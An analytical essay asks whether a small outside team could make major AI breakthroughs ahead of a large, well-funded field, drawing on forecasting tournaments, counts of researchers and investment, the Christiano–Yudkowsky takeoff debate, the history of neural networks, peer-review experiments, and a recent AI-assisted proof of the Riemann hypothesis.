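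Anyone who had judged vaccine researchers in March 2020 by the failure of US COVID testing would have been badly wrong. Several companies were racing to make a vaccine, with a large reward for success and trials to show which had succeeded, while for most of February American laboratories had one faulty test and no approved alternative. This was a bigger difference than any gap in competence between scientists and officials, since scientists at a CDC laboratory made the faulty kits, and the US government committed billions of dollars to vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

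The mRNA vaccines also give some support to critics of the field, because developers moved very fast in 2020 with an idea that funders had long undervalued. Katalin Karikó, whose research helped make these vaccines possible, had struggled for years to get grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995.

### Who saw AI progress coming?

Forecasts are a more direct test of people's judgement about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in world politics. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which about 8% get a gold medal.

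Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the same question in November 2021. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their predictions for an AI winning IMO gold by 2025. The Institute published its participants' forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

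| Forecaster | Probability of an AI gold by 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | over 16% |
| The Institute's experts | 8.6% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| The Institute's superforecasters | 2.3% |

In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. According to the company's announcement (Luong and Lockhart 2025), the contest's coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students', and the model worked in ordinary language within the time limit. A year earlier, the company's systems had reached only a silver-medal score, even though experts translated the problems into formal languages and the systems ran for two to three days. OpenAI's model also scored 35 points in 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his weblog that both models failed only on problem 6. Christiano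 had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving a year's hardest problem, which by his rule was problem 6 in 2025, so his doubts about this harder question held up that year.

Christiano had calculated beforehand how much credit Yudkowsky would earn if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so he earns log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. By the same measure, Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by about 2.8 bits, even though they made their forecasts months later.

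This counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only slightly, because it is a single event and everyone in the table thought it unlikely. Neither man had put much time into the question, and Yudkowsky had earlier lost money to a friend by underestimating AI. His view also wasn't especially unorthodox. One commenter on the bet thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%.

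The tournament's other AI questions have larger samples. Across the Olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Yet over all the questions scored so far, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts were in their own subjects. The skill superforecasters had proved on other topics carried over poorly to AI progress. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so the superforecasters weren't merely sceptical about technology.

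Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as Beckstead would have hoped. But combining opinions removes only the errors that people don't share, and most forecasters were wrong about AI in the same direction.

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and AI has kept progressing faster than the panel predicted. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

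The Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, describes a survey from that April and May. The panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The best model had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed. Since mid-2025, superforecasters had raised their rating of the impact AI will have by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, which brought the two groups' ratings close together.

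Mathematics surprised the panel most. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same panel, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took what they predicted for the next six months and expected it to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Most of the forecasts Todd himself got wrong predicted slower progress than occurred.

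Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey of that year's AI test scores were mostly close. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and probably followed AI closely. Forecasters have had more trouble with longer periods, and with deciding whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd blames part of his own error on expecting progress to slow back towards its older trend.

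Superforecasters have even misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In a survey the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary lost the nuance of the full report. By July, several AI systems had matched superforecasters on the benchmark, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

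### Predicting AI and building it

The experts were wrong about their own field, but they underestimated what it would achieve, so their mistake does not favor outside groups. If large AI companies keep beating the forecasts, they are stronger rivals than people thought, and an outside group is less likely to reach any result first. Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced the gold-medal scores, and Luong and Lockhart thank more than a hundred people by name.

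Yudkowsky's better forecast doesn't seem to have come from a technical idea that others lacked. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A person can be right that a problem is easier than most experts believe but not know how to solve it, or lack the money to try. Being right about pace doesn't seem to help much with other judgements about AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. So even an excellent forecasting record wouldn't establish whose view of the dangers to trust, let alone who could build the technology.

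Christiano also wrote before the result that a gold medal would tell him little about progress in crowded fields, because theorem proving had never attracted much investment. Someone who accepts the argument from neglect would expect surprises in such an area, and one came. But large companies had become interested in the problem by then, and they solved it.

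## How much effort a field has already spent

The argument from neglect is easier to check than the argument from incompetence, because anyone can count people and money, at least roughly. Someone who relies on this argument should know how small the field of AI was before the 2010s and how much it has grown since.

### Counting the field

In January 2014 MIRI published a rough estimate, co-written by Jonah Sinick, of the size of the AI field. By most of its measures, AI was about a tenth of computer science. A Microsoft database of academic work classified 106 of its 1,360 computer science journals as AI, along with about 10% of the computer science papers from 2005 to 2010. Adding computer vision, machine learning and language processing, which the database listed separately, brought AI's share of the papers to about 20%.

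Researchers were harder to count. One professional society for the field had about 7,000 members and another had more than 2,000, but the Microsoft database listed 260,000 AI authors. Many researchers never join a society, and many listed authors had probably written only a paper or two. The post also estimated that the US National Science Foundation spent $56 million on AI in 2011. That figure assumed that AI got a third of one division's budget and left out military and company money.

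The number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about half every five years until 2010. AI before 2010 was small by today's standards, but thousands of people had worked on it for decades, hardly any of them on general intelligence.

The latest figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It counts about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, when AI made up 41% of computer science papers. Its 2025 figures for AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, which exclude China, total about 523,000.

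Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, has grown faster than the number of papers. *The Importance of Being Earnest* (2015), a blog post by a longtime attendee, reports that the 2015 meeting grew by over 1,400 people, or nearly 60%, which implies about 2,400 attendees in 2014. Attendance reached 13,000 in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS proves machine learning at scale is hard* (2019), and 26,380 in 2025.

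Money has grown fastest of all, from $14.6 billion put into AI by companies and investors in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Data for earlier years is sparser, but Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* reports that by 2017, when the first AI Index came out, yearly venture capital for AI had grown sixfold since 2000.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent | Growth |
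| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers per year | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 2.5 times |
| NeurIPS attendance | about 2,400 (2014) | 26,380 (2025) | 11 times |
| Corporate investment | $14.6 billion (2013) | $581.7 billion (2025) | 40 times |

Each of these is a flawed measure of research effort. Paper counts miss much of what companies do, because industry wrote only about 11% of AI papers in 2024 but produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Attendance probably overstates the growth, because submissions to the 2015 conference rose by only 10%, and many of the extra people had come to find out what was going on. The investment figures include mergers and purchases of shares, which may pay for no research. Still, even the slowest-growing of the three measures more than doubled in 11 years.

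### What ten people's share comes to

Suppose discoveries fall to researchers in proportion to effort. A team's expected number of discoveries is then its share of the effort, multiplied by the number left to make. For that number, take ten, Yudkowsky's 2011 guess at how many major insights were missing. If the 7,000 members of the larger society were the whole field in 2014, a team of ten could expect to make

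(10 / 7,000) × 10 ≈ 0.014

of these discoveries, which is about one chance in 70 of making even one. Among the 523,000 authors and inventors of 2025, the same team could expect

(10 / 523,000) × 10 ≈ 0.0002,

or about one chance in 5,000.

This comparison exaggerates the fall because it sets a count of a society's members against a much broader count of authors and inventors. If the field in 2014 was the 260,000 listed authors, the team already had only one chance in 2,600, and its odds have since halved. The true fall is probably between twofold and 75-fold. If the number of researchers grew as fast as publications had been growing, the team's share in 2004 would have been about twice its 2014 share. AI as a whole was never small enough to give a team of ordinary researchers good odds of making one of these discoveries, let alone all ten.

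The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how many people a given probability implies are working on a problem. The invented example earlier gave an outside group a 0.02 chance of being first to a discovery. For a ten-person team of average ability, this implies that only about 500 people in the world are really looking, since 10 / 500 = 0.02. If each member does the work of ten average researchers, it implies that the rest of the world's effort equals that of about 5,000 average researchers. Either might be true of a particular problem, and someone who knows the area can check.

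The assumption of proportionality needs checking too, because if twice as many researchers made twice as many discoveries, each team would have a smaller share but find as much as before. But Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) describes evidence that most fields have progressed at a constant rate while their researchers multiplied. The number of people publishing astronomy papers, for example, seems to have grown tenfold in fifty years. If ten times as many people make the same progress, the average researcher contributes a tenth as much.

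There are at least two explanations for this. The easy discoveries may run out, so that everyone, including newcomers, has to work harder for the next one. Or most of the added researchers may contribute little, because they are less able or duplicate each other's work. In that case, a headcount overstates how much crowding hurts an excellent small team. The second explanation could let the argument from incompetence support the argument from neglect, but it needs evidence that the new researchers are weak. The MIRI post found little sign of low quality in AI at the time. About 13% of Turing Awards, computer science's highest prize, had gone to AI research, slightly more than AI's usual share of the field.

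### Crowded fields and smooth progress

Arguing with Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano said that if something is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it, and that most progress in fields with a lot of spending is gradual. When only a few people work on a problem, they leave large gains unclaimed, and a newcomer can make a big jump. In a crowded, well-funded field, somebody makes each easy discovery soon after it becomes possible, so progress comes in many small steps.

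Yudkowsky thought the board game Go was a counterexample. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, years before many people had expected it. In a September 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano replied that Go had progressed so much because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, according to DeepMind's figures. Christiano calculated that this gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate. It took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. After correcting for faster hardware and other factors, he settled on ten years as his best guess.

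Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked a measure in hindsight that made the history look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. In any case, ten years' progress is a large jump, and it fits the crowded-field model only because so few people had been working on Go. However, DeepMind already belonged to Google, and Christiano pointed out that AlphaGo had taken far more engineering than any earlier Go program. The jump was therefore made by a rich newcomer to a neglected field, as with the Olympiad medals in 2025.

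Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AGI would be more like an innovation or an industry. Christiano thought innovations rarely have a big impact at first, and attract people and money as they improve. Yudkowsky brought up the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that the plane had to get much better before it was important, and that flying became more like an industry as this happened. He added that the early plane's uselessness was closely related to why so few people had been working on it.

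The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano, who accepted that it was closer to a sudden jump than almost any other technology. But it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he estimated accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. So the most dramatic jump in the debate came from one of the largest projects of its time. It supports the idea that technology can leap, but it is very little evidence that small groups can produce such leaps.

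Yudkowsky's main reply was that small technical steps can have sudden effects. In another exchange that month, he and Christiano discussed whether a transformative AI must have slightly worse predecessors with almost as much impact. Yudkowsky granted that there would be predecessors, just as there was a reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction an hour before the first one did. But he pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Bitcoin is probably his best example of what an outside group could do, because its inventor had no standing in any field. However, it took years to become important, and many people copied it in the meantime.

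He also doubted that investors would be wise enough to make progress smooth. Shares connected with the Chinese property company Evergrande were falling sharply that week, although he had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. If financial markets react late, he argued, investors in AI may too. This is hard to reconcile with his book, which treats the share prices of large companies as the best example of efficiency. His point about AI is still fair, because far fewer people can start an AI company than can sell a share.

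Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about a more recent result from that autumn, EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. By one estimate, the best comparable version of DeepMind's program MuZero would have needed about four times as much. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, refuted Christiano's view of AI research. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold improvement didn't greatly surprise him. He added that DeepMind had not really been aiming to learn from so little practice, and that a much smaller academic group had held the previous record.

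Yudkowsky's reply was his strongest argument for small groups. He argued that if Christiano could excuse a jump because few people had worked on the problem since an earlier prototype, the last step to AGI might also come in an area neglected since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano thought such neglect was much less likely where a lot of money was at stake, and he considered the Atari test almost worthless economically. Their disagreement is therefore about whether people will recognize the value of the last steps to AGI before somebody takes them.

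Christiano was less certain than this may suggest. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles within a single year before it has doubled over any complete four-year period. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined. He had intended the one-year threshold to be faster than any historical precedent, but softened that claim when somebody pointed to two possible precedents in estimates of ancient world output. Both probabilities include takeoffs that start in the largest companies, so his probability for a fast takeoff started by an outside group must be lower.

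### Where does a field end?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the predictions of Christiano's model depend on how broadly a field is defined. Small startups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed. A defender of the model can say the field was uncrowded because only the startup was working on its particular problem, but software as a whole was crowded. Similarly, hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers started, but quite a few people were working on flight if balloons and airships count.

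Someone could explain away any surprise afterwards by defining the field more narrowly. Suppose a small group builds AGI with an unknown method, Technology X. AI was a crowded field, but only that group worked on Technology X, so its success wouldn't contradict the model. Kosoy asked why anyone should be confident beforehand that there is no Technology X.

The result of the earlier calculation also depends on how the field is defined. A ten-person team is a negligible part of AI. But if a hundred people worldwide were seriously trying to build AGI in 2008, which is only a guess, such a team was a tenth of that field. Someone who wants to show that a group has good odds can always define the field narrowly enough to do so.

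Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small area, people may not notice it until it has overtaken the old approach. In a large area, people notice it earlier and start investing in it, often about as much as they had invested in the old approach. He thought this had happened with solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

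Suppose the established approach scores 100 on some useful measure and improves by 20% a year, while an outside group's approach scores 20 and doubles every year.

| Year | Established approach | New approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 120 | 40 |
| 2 | 144 | 80 |
| 3 | 173 | 160 |
| 4 | 207 | 320 |

The new approach overtakes the old one in the fourth year, but anyone who sees the first three scores can tell that it will. A company with a thousand researchers could move a hundred of them to the new approach in the second year, so the group would face a rival ten times its size before the group was ahead of anyone. An estimate of the group's odds therefore has to count people who would switch in time, as well as those already working on the approach.

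Secrecy could prevent this. Christiano accepted that a private project might put in 20 person-years, or two years for a team of ten, before announcing anything, so that outsiders see a sudden jump. He thought surprises on this scale were becoming rarer as the field grew, because the same amount of work is a smaller share of the total.

Kosoy found it plausible that a small team with a promising result would attract so much money, to itself and its imitators, that it would stop being small. But this wouldn't make the result predictable long in advance. She thought a Technology X was unlikely to appear in any particular year, but she wouldn't be very surprised if one appeared within a decade. She also thought that a dangerous AI might need much less polishing than a commercial product, which would leave rivals less time to react. A participant who largely shared Christiano's view answered that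 an AI dangerous enough to worry about would be intelligent enough to produce billions of dollars of value, and so would be less likely to appear suddenly.

Another participant suggested judging startups as a group. If startup investors earned far more on average than other investors, small teams would regularly be finding what large companies miss. If they earned only somewhat more, the famous successes would be the lucky outcomes of ordinary risky investments. Kosoy replied that this comparison would measure only average returns, and that the expected path of AI progress can be smooth even if the actual path bends sharply, just as a lottery ticket has a steady expected value until the draw.

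### Do crowds make progress smooth?

Another commenter proposed a simple model in which the smoothness of progress depends on how much the available discoveries vary in size and how much total effort people spend looking for them. More effort makes progress smoother, but if the discoveries vary enough in size, even a huge field will progress in jumps.

Suppose all discoveries are the same size and occur independently. A small field that averages four a year will typically be above or below that average by about two (√4), or 50%. A field that averages 400 a year will typically be off by about 20 (√400), or 5%, so its progress looks smooth. Now suppose one possible discovery is worth 1,000 ordinary ones. In the year somebody makes it, the large field progresses (400 + 1,000) / 400 = 3.5 times as much as usual. Adding researchers makes this discovery happen sooner but doesn't reduce its size.

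A headcount alone isn't enough to predict whether a field will progress in jumps. The commenter thought progress is usually smooth, since even a brilliant insight leaves many practical details that take time to work out. Hanson had made a similar argument about Engelbart's laboratory. Kosoy thought that details matter less in software, where an idea can be closer to a working product.

Kosoy went further and suggested that the model reverses cause and effect, and that smooth progress is what draws many people into a field. If a field offers many small, profitable improvements, many people will work in it, because the work pays and they don't need to be exceptional to contribute. If it offers only a few very large discoveries, most people will stay away because few can contribute. On this view, the number of people in AI is evidence of the kind of progress AI is making today, but only weak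 evidence against a sharp change later.

The timing partly fits her account. Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, before most of the growth in money and attendance. The people who came to the 2015 conference to find out what was going on were reacting to progress others had made. But newcomers drawn by earlier progress can still use up easy discoveries. Christiano observed in 2021 that deep learning was producing fewer big surprises, and that a new idea was increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

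Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different kinds of outside group. A group trying to improve large language models competes with hundreds of thousands of people looking for the same improvements, so its odds of success have fallen a great deal since 2010. A group with a fundamentally different approach can argue that most of those people are looking elsewhere, so the field's growth has reduced its odds much less. It then has to explain why those people wouldn't adopt the approach once it began to work.

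## Whether AI research overlooks good ideas

Neural networks are the best-known case of an approach that most AI researchers dismissed and later adopted. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. For long stretches between 1969 and 2012, most of the field thought neural networks were a dead end, but today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

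### From *Perceptrons* to AlexNet

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what a network with a single layer of adjustable connections can do. The simplest example is a unit that should answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit gives each input a weight, *w₁* or *w₂*, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To answer yes to either input alone, it needs *w₁* > *t* and *w₂* > *t*. To answer no when both are off, it needs *t* ≥ 0. But then

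*w₁* + *w₂* > 2*t* ≥ *t*,

so it also answers yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

A second layer of connections solves this problem. Minsky and Papert knew that, but nobody had a good way to train several layers, and they guessed that larger networks would be sterile too. Their book probably sped up a decline that had already begun, as money went to programs that followed hand-written rules.

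Backpropagation, a training method for neural networks, caught on in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. It works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how each connection should change. By the late 1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques. Then researchers lost interest in neural networks a second time, because newer methods such as support vector machines were easier to train and did about as well on the small datasets of the time.

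In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme, led by Hinton, that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who still believed in neural networks. The funding was modest, and much of it paid for meetings.

They were vindicated in 2012, at an annual image-recognition contest. Each team's program learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in a collection called ImageNet, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. It made a "top-5 error" when the right answer wasn't among its five best guesses. AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built with their supervisor, Hinton, had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, about 42% lower than the runner-up's 26.2%.

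Before that victory, researchers had disregarded good results from neural networks, as one would expect if they were following fashion. Early in 2012, LeCun complained to the organizers of a leading computer vision conference that their reviewers had rejected a neural network paper with record results on several standard tests. Another conference accepted the paper the same year.

### Prejudice or missing hardware?

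Unsuitable hardware and software, rather than prejudice, may have held neural networks back, though the prejudice was real. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. An idea that loses this lottery can look like a failure for decades.

Some rough arithmetic supports her. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A workstation of the mid-1990s, at perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have needed

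5 × 10¹⁷ / 10⁸ = 5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or nearly 160 years. Krizhevsky's training run took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Those cards went on sale in late 2010, and the first ImageNet contest took place that year. Although most of the field had dismissed neural networks for decades, this particular result was therefore within reach for only about two years before somebody got it.

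Prejudice may also have delayed the data and the software. A few people had trained neural networks on graphics cards since the mid-2000s, and more would have done so if more had believed in the approach. Fei-Fei Li, who led the making of ImageNet, had trouble getting grants for it. Wider belief in neural networks could well have brought AlexNet forward by several years. It could hardly have brought it forward to 1995, because the video game industry paid for most of the progress in graphics cards, regardless of what AI researchers believed.

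Someone who was sure in 1995 that neural networks would win was therefore right but could do very little with that belief. In the terms of Yudkowsky's book, the field's low opinion of neural networks was a mistake, but for most of that time it was not exploitable.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chip designers now build for transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, and that this could hold back alternatives such as generating text by diffusion, which might turn out better in the long run. If so, the field may again be neglecting a good idea. But an outside group working on such an alternative has to run it on chips designed for transformers, and is likely to get worse results at first even if its idea is better.

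It is also debatable whether the advocates of neural networks were outsiders. Most of the field dismissed their approach, but Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were professors with salaries, students and laboratories. Hinton had been a fellow of the Royal Society since 1998 and won one of the field's main research prizes in 2005, seven years before AlexNet. They published in the same journals as everyone else and entered a contest that the established field had set up, so nobody could dispute the result for long. A group with no standing can take some encouragement from the success of their ideas, but has much less reason to expect the patience that universities showed them.

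Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever didn't stay ahead for long either. Google bought their three-person company in 2013, and by 2014 nearly every team in the contest was using neural networks. Although the field took decades to accept neural networks in general, it needed only about two years to copy a version that clearly worked.

### Two committees, one pile of papers

Neural networks are a single case, and people tell the story because it ended well, while approaches that were rightly dismissed are mostly forgotten. A less selective way to judge a field is to measure how well its members recognize good work, which the organizers of the NeurIPS conference have done twice.

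Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's programme chairs, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees that made their decisions independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

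| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This is better than chance, but not by a wide margin: committees choosing at random in 2021 would have rejected about 77% of each other's choices. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one picked 29 of the shared papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence think that year's true rate of agreement on accepted papers could be anywhere from under 40%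 to over 60%. But the larger 2021 experiment had almost the same result, so the field's growth doesn't seem to have made its reviewing much better or worse.

Seven years on, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had essentially no correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

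The result for accepted papers is less damning than it looks, because all of them had scored well and a correlation usually shrinks when the papers in a sample have similar scores. Citations are also a crude measure of value, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge. Still, it is hard to believe that the field reliably recognizes its best ideas when they first appear.

A field can fail to recognize an idea without losing it. Of the 680 rejected papers, 427 came out in other journals or conferences, and the rest were free to read online. Suppose a good paper has an even chance of acceptance at each conference. The chance that three in a row reject it is 0.5³, or one in eight. Such random errors delay good ideas, discourage some people and damage a few careers, but they seldom keep a large discovery hidden for long.

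A good idea could stay hidden if most reviewers shared the same error. Cortes and Lawrence argue in defence of inconsistency that it can keep reviewers from rejecting the same type of paper every time. Neither experiment could detect a shared prejudice, because both committees came from the same pool of researchers. If all of them had been prejudiced against a promising approach, both committees would have rejected it, and the organizers would have counted this as agreement. The experiments therefore show that reviewing is noisy, but they don't show whether reviewers share a bias that would leave a good approach for an outside group to pursue.

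### Gains that vanish

The field also makes the opposite mistake and accepts improvements that aren't real. A paper on a new method usually compares it with a baseline, an older method on the same task. Both have settings to tune, such as how much the program changes its connections at each step. Researchers have much more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the baseline.

Several teams have gone back and tuned the baselines. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom did this for programs that predict the next word of a text. After they had a computer search for good settings, a standard network design from 1997 beat the newer ones that had supposedly replaced it. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven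 with reasonable effort, and simple older techniques often beat six of those.

Research on today's language models has the same problem. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer and found that most made no meaningful difference. Many of the changes that helped were minor or came from people who had used the same code as Narang's team, so some gains may depend on undocumented details.

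More recent audits have also found smaller gains than inventors claimed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's connections during training. Inventors of new optimizers had said that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard choice, AdamW. After Wen's team tuned every optimizer with equal care, the best were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million connections, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. An outsider who tested an idea only on small models would not have seen this decline.

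Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined methods for teaching small models to reason. One popular test has 30 mathematics questions, so one extra correct answer adds more than three percentage points. Rerunning a model with different random numbers could change its score by several points. When they ran the comparisons properly, many gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, were much smaller than originally reported.

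These audits help the argument from incompetence in one respect, because they are some evidence that the number of researchers overstates the competition a careful small team faces. But the usual winner in them is an old method that everybody already had, so they don't uncover large missed discoveries. They also count against outsiders, who are no less prone to wishful comparisons than anyone else and often lack the resources to tune a rival's method properly. A group that announces a big gain over a standard method has to show who tuned that method, how hard they tried, and whether the gain survives at a larger scale.

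### What mathematicians had left undone

Mathematics should have less easy work left than AI research, because it has the advantages that Aaronson saw in theoretical computer science, including clear problems and credit for any outsider who solves one. If a lot is still undone in mathematics, the same is probably true of a messier field like AI research.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a far more powerful approach to replace large language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he used an example from mathematics to answer the objection that somebody would already have found that approach. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, even though a proof would have brought a million dollars and lasting fame. He added that a proof could be very hard to find and still look elegant in hindsight. He conceded that sudden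 breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, and gave wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

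So Byrnes was right that a provable and extremely valuable result can stay unproved for a very long time, in this case 167 years. The proof may also turn out to be simpler than it first looked. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and a version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines.

How the proof came about is less encouraging for a small group. Byrnes had imagined a critic saying that the problem would have been solved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, and he replied that this was possible but not certain. The critic's guess looks better now, although the companies spent their billions on AI in general rather than on this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right place,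 after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs 41 days, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November, so once the pieces and tools were available, somebody put them together within weeks.

One famous theorem is weak evidence about a whole field, and AI companies may have chosen famous problems that happened to be easy. To address this, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four. AI also didn't succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

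This happened very quickly. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI had helped solve only three problems from five well-known lists that year, and called the effect on mathematics hard to measure. Experts couldn't tell how close the other problems were to being solved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

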